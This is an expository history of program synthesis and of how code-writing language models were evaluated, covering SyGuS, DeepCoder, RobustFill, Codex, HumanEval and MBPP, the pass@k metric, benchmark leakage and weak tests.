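By 2013, research groups were using similar searches to learn from examples, repair programs, speed up machine code and find facts about loops, but each had its own format and test problems. A group led by Rajeev Alur proposed a common format, *syntax-guided synthesis* or SyGuS. A problem in this format has a logical theory that fixes the available operations and what they mean, a formula that the program must satisfy, and a grammar that lists the allowed programs. For example, when the task is to find the larger of two numbers, x and y, the grammar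 allows x, y, 0, 1, addition, subtraction, comparisons and conditionals.

The common format made a yearly contest possible. In 2015, eight solvers competed in three tracks: whole-number arithmetic with conditionals, facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, and a general track. The solvers used enumeration, random search, constraint solving and machine learning. The contest could compare these methods on problems that no single developer had chosen, which most reports from the 1970s had not done.

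Many of the problems are about *bit vectors*, fixed-length rows of zeros and ones, which processors handle very quickly. Thakkar, in *LLMs + Program Synthesis*, gives an example of such a task: turn the rightmost group of ones into zeros, so that 10110 becomes 10000 and 01010 becomes 01000. The answer is

`x & (1 + (x | (x - 1)))`

where `&` keeps the ones that both numbers have and `|` keeps the ones that either has. For 10110, subtracting 1 gives 10101, and combining that with the original by `|` gives 10111. Adding 1 carries through the whole group and leaves 11000, and the only one that this shares with 10110 is at the far left. Few programmers would think of this formula, but it has only four operations, so a machine can find it by search.

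Thakkar also reports results from a 2024 study by Li, Parsert and Polgreen, which tested solvers on 609 problems from the contest and also tested a language model. Each solver had ten minutes per problem. Thakkar lists two solvers that used only logic or search. The better of the two was cvc5, a general constraint solver that can also synthesize programs, and the other enumerated programs.

| Kind of problem | Number | Solved by cvc5 | Solved by plain enumeration |
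|---|---|---|---|
| Bit vectors | 384 | 292 (76%) | 143 (37%) |
| Whole-number arithmetic | 87 | 43 (49%) | 25 (29%) |
| Facts about loops | 138 | 80 (58%) | 21 (15%) |
| All | 609 | 415 (68%) | 189 (31%) |

These are not the contest's own results. Polgreen, in *Making The Most Out Of Large Language Models For Program Synthesis*, explains that the researchers allowed every operation in the theory instead of limiting the search to the narrower grammars, which makes it harder. She also describes their enumerators as naive, so a carefully built one would do better than 31 percent.

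The length of the solution mattered most. Polgreen found that enumerative solvers are very good at problems with short solutions, as expected, since the number of candidates grows rapidly with length. The successful solutions Thakkar lists for one improved search had fewer than three operators. Polgreen judged that writing a formal model of a whole system from a description was far beyond enumerative solvers, and that even much smaller problems were too hard for them.

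### A language for each kind of task

Search succeeded where a useful program could be short, and a well-chosen language makes programs short. Nadia Polikarpova's talk *big ideas program synthesis* gives the example of extracting "Nadia" from "Nadia Polikarpova". Her language has the input x, a space and the number 0, with operations that join two texts, cut out part of a text, and find where one text occurs in another. The program `x[0..find(x, " ")]` takes the text from the beginning up to the first space. Its depth is 2, and the language contains only 266 text expressions of depth 2 or less. In machine code, the same job would take a loop and many instructions.

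A small language also improves the guesses, because the more programs a search covers, the more it will find that fit the examples by accident. Solar-Lezama's course, *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, describes how researchers came to design the space of programs to exclude undesirable ones, which earlier systems had done only by searching a short fixed list. FlashFill cannot propose a program that sorts letters or counts vowels, so it never returns one that happens to fit the examples.

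The remaining condition is that users can easily say what they want. Solar-Lezama told MIT CSAIL Alliances that synthesis suits fields where small programs are useful and people already have a natural way to convey the task. His example was extracting data from log files, where a biologist or an accountant can point to a few pieces of text and show where each should go.

Most of the results that Gulwani and colleagues list came with their own language. FlashExtract extracts data from text files and web pages, and Microsoft included it in a Windows 10 tool for administrators. FlashRelate turns irregular spreadsheets into proper tables. Other systems round numbers, reformat dates, solve school geometry problems and continue repeating drawings. Patrice Godefroid and Ankur Taly worked out exact logical descriptions of 534 Intel processor instructions. They used program templates, each with a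 fixed set of inputs that could distinguish any two candidates built from it.

Designing such a language takes skill. Besides being the right size to search, it should have operations that are easy to run backward and programs that people can read. Gulwani and colleagues recommend writing programs by hand for many tasks in the field, then turning the patterns that recur into the language's operations. Rich and Waters had collected their clichés in much the same way. But here the designer supplies a few operations and the search combines them, whereas the rules in PECOS also had to specify how to build the program.

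The search could be general, so researchers packaged it for reuse. Microsoft's PROSE framework takes a language and some information about how its operations run in reverse, and produces a synthesizer for that language. Sketch also became an engine for building synthesizers. With these frameworks, building a synthesizer for a new kind of task took much less work, but their designers assumed that each kind would need its own.

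Better pruning only delayed the point at which the search failed. In 2017 Gulwani and colleagues wrote that synthesis still rarely applied to industrial-size projects, and they hoped for progress from better algorithms and cleverer use of knowledge about each field. Anyone who wanted a synthesizer for a new field therefore expected to start by designing a language for it.

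## Learning to program from data before general models

FlashFill and similar systems each began with someone designing a small language. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) began instead with programs that people had already written. *On the Naturalness of Software* argued that programming languages allow endless variety, but that the programs people actually write are mostly simple and repetitive, like everyday speech. Research on human language had relied on hand-written grammars in the 1960s and on logic in the 1970s and 1980s, and it advanced quickly only when researchers turned to statistics from large collections of text. Hindle and colleagues expected the same approach to work on code. They are the main exception to the belief that programming would need its own methods, because their method came from work on English.

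### How predictable code is

They used the *n-gram model*, a very simple language model that predicts the next token by counting. A trigram model bases its prediction on the previous two tokens. If `i <` occurs 200 times in a project and `n` follows it 50 times, the model gives `n` a probability of one-quarter after `i <`. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens there are a trillion possible triples, and most of them never occur in any project, so the model also reserves a little probability for triples absent from its training data.

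"Predictable" has an exact meaning here. The researchers ran the model over code that they had kept out of the counting, and at each position they noted the probability p that it had given to the token that actually came next. They then averaged the negative logarithms:

H = −(1/n) · Σ log₂ p(token i, given the tokens before it)

The result, called *cross-entropy*, is measured in bits. A token with a probability of one-half adds one bit to the sum, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten. An average of 3 bits means that guessing the next token is about as hard as picking among eight equally likely tokens, and each additional bit doubles the number of choices.

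The model's average uncertainty about the next word of English was about 10 bits when it ignored context and just under 8 when it used the preceding words. For ten Java projects, it was between 3 and 4 bits, and in some cases under 2. Guessing the next token of Java was therefore like choosing among 8 to 16 candidates, compared with more than two hundred for the next word of English.

Java's strict grammar, which requires every open bracket to be closed, does not fully explain the difference. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. If grammar were the whole explanation, a model of one project would predict the others equally well, but every project was easier to predict from its own code. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) cites later work that also found that simple features of syntax do not fully explain the repetition.

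The comparison with English is weaker because the English came from two broad collections covering many writers and subjects, while each Java model learned from a single project. Other researchers later found that technical English from a programmers' help site was about as repetitive as code. But only the low figure for code matters for predicting code, and it does not depend on the comparison.

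Hindle and colleagues built such a tool for Eclipse, a popular program for writing Java. Eclipse already suggested tokens that the rules of Java allowed next, and the researchers added suggestions from the trigram model, which predicted the most likely tokens. The combined tool showed Eclipse's suggestions when they included long words, and otherwise filled half the list from the model. They set aside 200 files from five projects and counted the keystrokes that correct suggestions would have saved.

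| Suggestions shown | Saved by Eclipse alone | Saved with the model added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42,743 | 68,798 | 61% |
| 6 | 77,245 | 103,100 | 33% |
| 10 | 95,318 | 120,750 | 27% |

About half of the model's correct suggestions were project-specific names, not Java keywords. No programmers took part, so the figures measure how often the list of suggestions included the right token and don't account for the time it takes to read the list.

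Other researchers used the same predictability to complete code, find defects and restore meaningful variable names in code that had lost them. Hindle and colleagues wrote that, with a good enough model, a programmer could produce most of a program by pressing the tab key, although they would settle for much less. They also proposed learning to translate between English and code from existing pairs, such as a change to a program and the message its author had attached. The 2016 version of *On the Naturalness of Software* added questions and answers from programming forums as another source. But they found that the best model of a project was one trained on that project rather than on a wider range of code.

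### DeepCoder and RobustFill

Researchers who wanted to generate whole programs mostly combined neural networks with the small languages used in search-based synthesis. In *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016), a network estimates from input-output examples which operations the program contains, and a conventional search then looks for the program, trying those operations first.

A DeepCoder program is a short series of steps on whole numbers and lists, built from 34 functions such as sorting, reversing, or multiplying every item by 4. In one of the paper's examples, the input is the list −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 and the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4, sorts them and reverses the result. A person can see that every output is negative, that each is 4 times a number in the input, and that the outputs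 run from high to low. DeepCoder's neural network learns to use clues like these. Given five examples of a program's inputs and outputs, it estimates the probability that each of the 34 functions appears in the program.

The search begins with the few most probable functions. If it finds no program that fits, it adds the next most probable and starts again, so a wrong estimate slows the search but does not rule out the right answer. If the time to search for a five-step program grows as the fifth power of the number of functions, halving that number makes the search 32 times faster.

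Training the network required far more programs with examples than anyone had collected, so Balog and colleagues generated them. They listed programs in the language, dropped those with an obvious shorter equivalent, worked out which inputs were valid and ran the programs to get the outputs. They tested on three-step programs that behaved differently from every program in the training set. The table gives the time limit at which each search solved 20 percent of the 500 test tasks. Searches without the network relied only on how common each function was overall.

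| Search | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 0.08 seconds | 0.0013 seconds |
| λ², the 2015 system by Feser, Chaudhuri and Dillig | 18.9 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Sketch | over 1,000 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

The advantage shrank on harder tasks. To solve 60 percent of them, enumeration was 31 times faster with the network and λ² only 6 times faster. Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write the entire program token by token, like a language model. It needed 292 seconds to solve the same 20 percent and matched the other methods only on programs of one or two steps. They thought a better network or training procedure might improve these results, but in 2016 there was good reason to keep the search.

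DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems from programming contests, such as finding the least a shopper must pay for k paintings (sort the prices, take the first k, add them up). Its programming language had no explicit loops, and Balog and colleagues suspected that their examples, which included numbers as large as 256, revealed more about the program than typical examples would.

The following year, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) got much better results with *RobustFill*, a network that wrote the whole program. Its programs, in a language similar to FlashFill's, joined up to ten pieces of text, each produced by one of about 30 million possible expressions. The network read the examples character by character and wrote a program from a vocabulary of 430 tokens. Only a few hundred real spreadsheet tasks were available, so they trained it on 256 million random programs, run on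 random strings of characters that looked nothing like names or addresses. Training took about a day on two graphics processors.

The network was tested on 205 tasks from real Excel spreadsheets. It received four examples of each and had to get six more exactly right. It solved 92 percent of the tasks, while the best earlier neural system had solved 34 percent. Excel's FlashFill also solved 92 percent, but its developers had used these same tasks to build it, so the tie probably overstates FlashFill's ability. When the examples contained typing errors, as when a user turns "john Smith" into "Smith, Jhn", the network still solved 80 percent. FlashFill solved 6 percent, because it looks for programs that reproduce every example exactly. Devlin and colleagues had added random errors to the network's training data and chosen the program whose output came closest to the examples.

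The score of 92 percent also depended on running the candidate programs. The network generated up to 1,000 candidates, and the system kept the most probable one that fit the four examples. With only one attempt, the network's program fit the examples about half the time. Later language models for code also relied on generating many programs and running them to select one.

### A synthesizer for every domain

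RobustFill learned from random data and worked on real tasks, but networks trained on generated data did not always do as well on new data. In *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (2019), Shin, Kant and colleagues studied networks that wrote programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. A network trained on a standard set of generated programs got 73.5 percent of the test set right. When they kept the test programs but replaced the example grids with new random ones, its score fell to 27.9 percent. It scored 0.64 percent on programs with one loop inside another, which were rare in the training data.

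The strangest failures were on programs without loops or conditions. The network solved 73 percent of those with eight commands but only 16 percent of those with a single command, which any simple search would find. Every program in the training set had at least two commands, including at least one move. The network had learned patterns peculiar to the program that generated its data, along with the meaning of Karel. Training on more varied grids helped a great deal. On one set of grids crowded with markers, it raised the accuracy of the same network design from 1.3 to 70.2 percent.

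Google researchers tried to avoid both the special language and the generated programs. In *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, Abolafia, Norouzi and Le (2018) used a language with only eight commands that can still express any computation. Their network wrote programs at random, a scoring function gave partial credit for nearly correct output, and the network trained repeatedly on the best programs so far. It found correct programs for most of the tasks. But the researchers trained a separate network for each task, such as reversing a string, so nothing learned on one task carried over to the next. Friedberg's 1958 learning machine had the same limitation.

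Evan Pu, who had built several neural synthesizers, described the work involved in a blog post, *fine-tuned llm as program writers* (2022). He wrote that a synthesizer runs an interpreter backwards, because it has to recover a program's text from what the program does. Since this is hard, it had seemed reasonable to build a separate synthesizer for each domain. The designer needed a language that expressed the domain's tasks concisely and a network that could read the domain's specifications, write legal programs and learn from the data. Changing any of these could force changes in the others, a process Pu called a "messy co-evolution".

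In the post, Pu tried a language model on a toy task. Each request lists points on a grid, some inside a rectangle and some outside, and the program is the four numbers that define the rectangle. For example, `11+33+04-41-` means the rectangle must contain (1,1) and (3,3) but not (0,4) or (4,1), and `[1,3,1,4]` is a correct answer. OpenAI's code model Codex could not solve his example from a prompt. Pu then fine-tuned a much smaller pretrained model on generated pairs of requests and rectangles, and it beat the synthesizers he had built for comparison.

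His figures also show why small gains in predicting each token greatly raise the chance of getting a whole program right. Early in the fine-tuning, the model had on average a 1 in 3.25 chance of producing each token of the nine-token answer, and so about a 1 in 40,000 chance of getting them all right. Later the chance per token rose to 1 in 1.64, and the chance for the whole answer to 1 in 86. Pu judged that 20 attempts per task would be enough, since other rectangles might also be correct.

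With the pretrained model, Pu did not have to design a network, because both the request and the program were text. Pu still had to generate training data for the task, which is easy for rectangles and much harder for ordinary software.

### Paying programmers for data

A startup called NEAR ran into the shortage of data when it tried to build a system that solved programming contest problems. NEAR dates its beginnings to 2017, when Illia Polosukhin and Alexander Skidanov set out to make AI models that write code from ordinary language. Polosukhin had just co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. In May 2018, Skidanov, in *Are we close to machines solving ICPC problems?*, explained the difficulties to the users of Codeforces, a contest website. (The ICPC is the main contest for university teams.)

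Public code was plentiful but hard to learn from. Commit messages often made no sense to anyone outside the project, and the description at the top of a function usually explained how to use it, not how it worked. Contest archives were cleaner, with short programs that almost certainly solved the stated problem. But Skidanov estimated that his group could obtain only about 50,000 different problems with solutions. A third of them were easy, and many included irrelevant stories, such as people finding a palindrome while out for a walk.

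Many problems also required knowledge that the problem statement did not contain. One was to count the triples in a list of up to 5,000 numbers that have an XOR of zero and could be the sides of a triangle. (XOR compares numbers bit by bit.) The roughly 21 billion triples are too many to try. A contestant knows that the longest side of a triangle must be shorter than the other two together, and that if the XOR is zero, any two of the numbers determine the third. It is therefore enough to go through the 12.5 million pairs and look up the third number. Only a few of the 50,000 problems used XOR in this way, and only a few dozen involved the sides of triangles. Skidanov saw three possible solutions: learning from very few examples, giving the model outside knowledge, or generating more varied data. He considered all three open problems, and nobody even knew how to represent the outside knowledge.

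The last difficulty was that networks make mistakes. One wrong token usually breaks a program, whereas a translation with one wrong word can still be useful. A network that gets each token right 99 percent of the time will make at least one error in 87 percent of programs that are 200 tokens long.

Skidanov thought few people studied the problem because researchers preferred to work with existing datasets. When one company released a set of database questions, several papers on it followed immediately, although he considered the dataset's quality very low. NEAR therefore paid Codeforces users to produce better data. They rewrote problems without the stories and described existing solutions in plain instructions. By the time of the post, NEAR had spent more than $10,000 on two such projects and was starting three more.

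Zavershynskyi, Skidanov and Polosukhin (2018), in *NAPS*, published the first result, with 2,231 labeled examples for training and 485 for testing. The descriptions were nearly programs themselves, such as "You have to set var2 to 2." The best network still solved only 8.8 percent of the test problems, even though it could try 64 programs and keep one that passed the sample tests. Building in knowledge about programs still helped, since that network built programs as trees that had to obey the language's grammar, while the best network that wrote plain sequences of tokens solved 4.7 percent. Polosukhin and Skidanov had earlier generated a larger set of problems, but in *Neural Program Search* (2018) they thought it unlikely that a model trained on it would handle new types of algorithm.

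These projects showed that a network could learn what designers had previously supplied by hand, such as which operations to try first and how to allow for a typing mistake. None asked a single large model, pretrained on broad text, to write programs in an ordinary programming language. Hindle and colleagues had used Java, but their models looked back only a few tokens and learned from small collections. The neural synthesizers learned from millions of examples, nearly all computer-generated in a language made for the purpose. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) wrote that Python and C++ had mostly been out of reach for synthesis, and asked whether models built for natural language could write code in such languages. They noted that the model would learn the grammar from the data, so nobody would have to build it in.

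## The first measurements of general language models on code

Users of GPT-3 had been posting its programs online for a year when Austin and colleagues asked in 2021 whether models built for natural language could write Python. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in mid-2020. That July the web developer Sharif Shameem showed a tool built on it that turned requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon" into the code for a web page. A press article, *OpenAI's GPT-3*, quotes John Carmack, a pioneer of 3D graphics in video games, on the "almost accidental" discovery that GPT-3 could "sort of write code". By November The New York Times had covered the ability for general readers in *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020). A later Times article, *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code*, reported that the programs were short and simple, and that they had surprised even the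 researchers who built GPT-3.

Demonstrations like Shameem's have the same weakness as the reports on hand-built systems, whose builders mostly chose the examples. In the summer of 2021 two groups, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI and Austin and colleagues at Google, published success rates on fixed sets of problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI group called GPT-3's early programming "rudimentary" but exciting. It prompted them to train a model on code, which they named Codex. (OpenAI launched a coding agent under the same name in May 2025, according to a note on its web page *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021).)

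### One request, from prompt to tests

Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small programming problems, called HumanEval. One is to write a function that checks whether a number is prime. The prompt begins with `def is_prime(n):`, which starts the definition of a Python function named is_prime with an input called n. Next comes a *docstring*, a description that programmers put at the top of a function. Here it describes a function that returns true if the number is prime and false otherwise, and it includes seven examples, such as true for 101 and false for 1.

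Software splits the prompt into tokens. Python uses indentation to show which lines belong together, so Codex has special tokens for runs of spaces, which reduce the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30 percent. The model then writes the body of the function one sampled token at a time. It could go on to write more functions, so the software stops it when a new line begins with a word such as `def` or `class`. The software joins the header and the body and runs the result on test inputs inside a sealed environment, because a program that nobody has read could damage the computer. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program must pass all of its tests to count.

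The paper prints eight programs that Codex wrote for this request, of which three passed. Three of the five failures had the same bug. They tried every number from 2 to n − 1 as a divisor and returned true if none divided n. For n = 1 there are no numbers to try, so they wrongly returned true, although the docstring gives that case. Another failure contained only a reminder to write the function later, which is a likely continuation because programmers often leave such reminders in unfinished files.

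Many earlier studies had scored a program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. But correct programs for the same task can look quite different, and a wrong program may differ from the reference by a single character. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often got higher similarity scores than correct ones, and Austin and colleagues found little relation between similarity and correctness.

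### How many tries a problem takes

If a model can try several times, its score depends on the number of tries. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. If a single sample is right with probability p, then all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen and colleagues show three problems with very different values of p for their largest Codex model. The easiest is to add 1 to every number in a list. The next is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The hardest is to undo an encoding that rotates each group of three letters in a text.

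| Problem | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to each number | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Add up certain odd numbers | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Undo the rotated letters | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average (pass@k for the three) | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one try and 46.8 percent with ten. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved about 97 percent with ten tries. Because Codex nearly always solved some problems and almost never solved others, its ten-try score cannot be calculated from its single-try score alone.

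In practice nobody knows p, and the obvious shortcut of estimating it from a few samples and putting it into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that were correct, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples taken from the pile are all wrong. With the eight programs for prime numbers and k = 2, there are 28 possible pairs, and 10 of them consist of two wrong programs, so the estimate is 1 − 10/28, or 64 percent. The shortcut gives 61 percent, because it allows the same wrong program to be drawn twice.

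A high pass@100 also helps only someone who has tests to pick out a correct sample. A programmer who asks for a function usually has no tests and wants one answer. Chen and colleagues tried picking the sample with the highest average probability per token. One version of Codex solved 37.7 percent of the problems with a single try, 44.5 percent when the sample was picked this way, and 77.5 percent when it was picked using the tests.

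### Codex, and why GPT-3 scored zero

OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on Python files from 54 million public software projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Starting from GPT models sped up training but did not improve the result. After the researchers removed files that looked machine-generated, 159 gigabytes remained. The table compares Codex with two models from outside OpenAI, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, both trained on a broad mixture of text that was 8 percent GitHub code.

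| Model | Parameters | 1 try | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, small | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, largest | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex, with further fine-tuning on correct single functions | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The paper's summary gives slightly lower figures, 11.4 percent for GPT-J and 70.2 percent for the largest Codex with 100 samples. The largest free model from Tabnine, a leading code-completion product, solved 2.6 percent with one try.

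The summary also states that GPT-3 solved 0 percent of the problems. This seems to contradict the observation that prompted the project, that GPT-3 could write simple programs. Part of the explanation is size. The GPT model in the main comparison had 12 billion parameters, while the full GPT-3 has 175 billion, and Austin and colleagues found that size made a large difference. The standards also differed. A web page with a slightly wrong button still impresses a viewer, but a HumanEval program that fails even one test scores nothing. Shameem's audience also saw only requests that he had chosen, whereas the HumanEval score counts every problem, easy or hard.

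The remaining factor seems to be the amount of code in the training text. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were trained on much more code, solved some of the problems even though they were smaller than the GPT model that scored zero. GPT models of about their size stayed near zero even with 100 samples. So GPT-3 could probably program a little, but its smaller versions did so too unreliably for this test to detect. Only anecdotes support the stronger impression that the demonstrations gave.

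### A general model that had seen little code

The Google experiment is a better test of what general pretraining can do, because the researchers did not fine-tune their models on a large body of code first. Austin and colleagues used models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters, pretrained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. They did not deliberately include source code files, but pages that mix code with text, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, supplied 18.7 billion of the 2.81 trillion tokens, or about 0.7 percent.

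Austin and colleagues built their test, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), from 974 problems written by workers with a basic knowledge of Python. Each problem has a short description, a solution and three tests. Half of the reference solutions have five lines or fewer. One typical problem is to find the larger of two numbers, a task for which Manna and Waldinger had derived a program by proof. The researchers set aside 500 problems for testing. They put three solved examples into the prompt before each request and drew 80 samples per problem. At least one sample passed all three tests on 59.6 percent of the problems.

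The results depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. Without any, the largest model solved 43.2 percent of the problems. The figure of 59.6 percent comes from the best set of examples, and some other sets worked much worse, so a user who picked examples at random should have expected a lower score. The model sometimes copied a data structure from an example into a problem that did not need it. It was also unreliable. Only about one sample in six was correct, and for many of the problems the model solved, just one or two of the 80 samples worked.

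The share of problems solved rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, with no sign of slowing at 137 billion parameters. On 100 of the problems, models with 8, 68 and 137 billion parameters solved 35, 48 and 63 percent. After the researchers clarified vague descriptions and repaired faulty tests for those problems, the same models solved 45, 61 and 79 percent, so some of the earlier failures were due to the descriptions and tests.

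The mistakes reflect the models' training to predict text. When asked for a program to find the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits (321 for 1, 2 and 3), the model wrote one that returned the largest digit, 3. Programs that find the largest item in a list are far more common on the web. The largest model rarely made syntax errors, and 63 percent of its failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer.

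Austin and colleagues also tried something close to the dialogue that Rich and Waters had imagined, although here the person found the gaps in the request. The description of one problem mentioned only the most common words in a dictionary, but the tests required the top four, in descending order. The model missed this, then corrected its program when a person told it to sort the words, reverse the order and return four. Of 50 problems, the model solved 30 percent with one sample and no help, 55 percent after one single-sentence hint, and more than 65 percent after up to four hints. One hint helped more than letting the model try five times.

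### Had the models memorized the answers?

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include solutions to the problems used to test it. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote their problems by hand. More than ten public projects on GitHub, for example, contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces, which made those problems unsuitable for testing Codex. They also cite a study that compared generated code with the training data and found identical passages in less than 0.1 percent of cases, mostly common expressions.

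Austin and colleagues searched their pretraining text for lines from the MBPP solutions. For 32 of the 974 problems, or 3.3 percent, a single document contained more than half of the solution's lines. For 91.5 percent, at most one or two lines matched. This rules out wholesale line-for-line copying of these solutions, but the search would miss a copy with renamed variables, and they accepted that tasks as simple as reversing a string must occur in the training data in some form. The 2021 scores probably depended little on memorized answers and a good deal on the many similar functions in the training data.

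That defense weakened once the problems were public. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a HumanEval problem to four recent base models, which are models with no training after pretraining, and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered problem 66 and then wrote out the descriptions and reference solutions of problems 67 to 70 in order, though none of that text was in its prompt. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. The researchers counted a problem as recited only if the description and the whole reference solution matched, and recalculated each score with the recited problems counted as failures.

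| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | HumanEval score | Score with recited problems counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% |

The adjustment in the last column is deliberately harsh, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized. It makes the scores of MiMo and ERNIE useless as evidence of skill. DeepSeek's model still scores more than twice the 28.8 percent that Codex achieved in 2021, and it scores 60 percent if the researchers also strike out problems for which it recited only the description. The test can miss problems that a model memorized but did not recite, but memorization is unlikely to explain most of a gap that large. MBPP has leaked much less. ERNIE recited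 9.2 percent of the MBPP problems, and the other three models recited almost none.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

MBPP checks each program with only three tests, so incorrect programs can pass. One problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word. The letter occurs at most twice in each test, as in "hello" with the letter l, and every solution from the largest model passed by deleting all the occurrences. The prompt also contained the same three tests that the grader used, and very occasionally the model wrote a program that fit only those tests. Asked to recognize Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, it wrote a program that returned true for 383, the only Woodall number in the tests, and false for everything else.

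Austin and colleagues checked how common such successes were by writing harder tests for 50 of the problems. The model had solved 33 of them by the original tests but only 29 by the harder ones, so about 12 percent of its apparent solutions were wrong. The model solved only three fewer problems when it was shown one test instead of three, which suggests that it seldom worked backward from the tests.

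Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, expanded the tests for HumanEval about 80-fold. They had ChatGPT propose around 30 tricky inputs for each problem, then generated many more by automatically making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A program failed if its output on any input differed from that of a reference solution. When a problem did not make clear which inputs were allowed, they added explicit conditions so that programs would not fail on invalid inputs.

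With one attempt per problem, GPT-4 solved 88.4 percent of the problems on the original tests and 76.2 percent on the expanded set, HumanEval+. ChatGPT fell from 73.2 to 63.4 percent. For both models, about one in seven solutions that passed the original tests was wrong, close to what Austin and colleagues had estimated from 50 problems. Weak tests had also distorted comparisons between models. Two models with freely available weights had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but scored higher on the new ones.

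Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions, or 11 percent. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The solution for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets, which made the 30-day limit apply to every month. None of the original tests caught the error. Careful programmers had made these mistakes in tiny functions, and researchers later found mistakes in formal specifications too.

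Scores fall more on the expanded tests when a model reproduces memorized solutions, perhaps because some of those solutions are wrong. In the 2026 comparison, ERNIE's score fell from 100 percent on HumanEval to 84.8 percent on HumanEval+, while DeepSeek's fell from 76.4 to 70.7 percent.

### Were the problems too easy?

Chen and colleagues compared HumanEval to easy job interview questions, and thought a strong student who had just finished an introductory course would beat their largest model. Both groups found that performance fell as requests grew longer. The OpenAI group built artificial requests by chaining simple steps, such as changing a text to lower case or removing every third letter. Each additional step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can carry out two such steps in a row can usually carry out ten. At a factor of 2.5, five more steps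 would leave about one percent of the original rate.

Codex also made mistakes in matching instructions to variables. When asked to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of the four numbers, it changed y and x but left w unchanged and did not return the product.

Codex scored far lower on APPS, a set of real contest problems. With one attempt per problem, it solved 4.1 percent of the introductory problems and 0.02 percent of those at competition level. The problem statements included three examples, so Chen and colleagues also sampled 1,000 programs per problem and kept the ones that passed those examples. Taking one of the remaining programs for each problem raised the scores to 22.8 percent and 3.0 percent. RobustFill had chosen among its programs in the same way. Austin and colleagues suggested that contest statements obscure the method with a story, and that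 plain descriptions measure programming more directly. They conceded that MBPP did not cover the breadth and complexity of real programs, and that the model solved mainly its shortest and simplest problems.

By 2024 or 2025, the best models scored about 95 percent on both HumanEval and MBPP, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), which attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the problems rather than to the models. Another review, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), describes even the versions with expanded tests as useful only for comparison with earlier work. Researchers moved on to tasks from real software projects, and the best score on one popular set of these had reached 97 percent by September 2026.

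### Predicting what a program does

Austin and colleagues were most troubled by how poorly their largest model predicted what a program would return. Given only a correct MBPP solution and an input, it was right 16.4 percent of the time. Adding two examples of inputs and outputs raised this to 28.8 percent, the best result in any version of the experiment. But the model scored 28.6 percent when given a description and two examples without the code, so it seemed to be guessing from the pattern of the examples and hardly using the program. Fine-tuning on several thousand such questions helped little.

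Austin and colleagues thought that a model must at least be able to predict a program's output on simple inputs before it can be said to understand the programs it writes. They added that their test was perhaps slightly unfair, since they had not trained the model on a large collection of program runs.

Later models have largely overcome this weakness for short runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes a benchmark of 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them from hard contest problems. The models cannot run any code. One program reads a row of zeros and ones and updates two counters at each character. It prints 9 for a row of five characters and 251,502 for a row of 1,002. The models had to predict both outputs and the values of the variables at a point inside the loop and just after it. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.6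 Sol. The table gives its results when it could write out long reasoning before answering and when the researchers set this to a minimum.

| What the model had to predict | With reasoning | With minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
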